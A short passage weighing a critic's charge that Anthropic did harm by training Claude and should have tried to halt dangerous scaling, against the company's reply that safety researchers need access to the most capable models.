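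If the charge is right, Anthropic could have done harm by training Claude even if its choices to publish Constitutional AI and hold back Claude were consistent with each other. The critic would have preferred the founders to stop after seeing GPT-1, look for allies and try to prevent dangerous scaling. Anthropic's reply is the same reason it gave for existing, that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. People who accept that argument can judge the company by what it published and held back, but others will think both decisions came too late.
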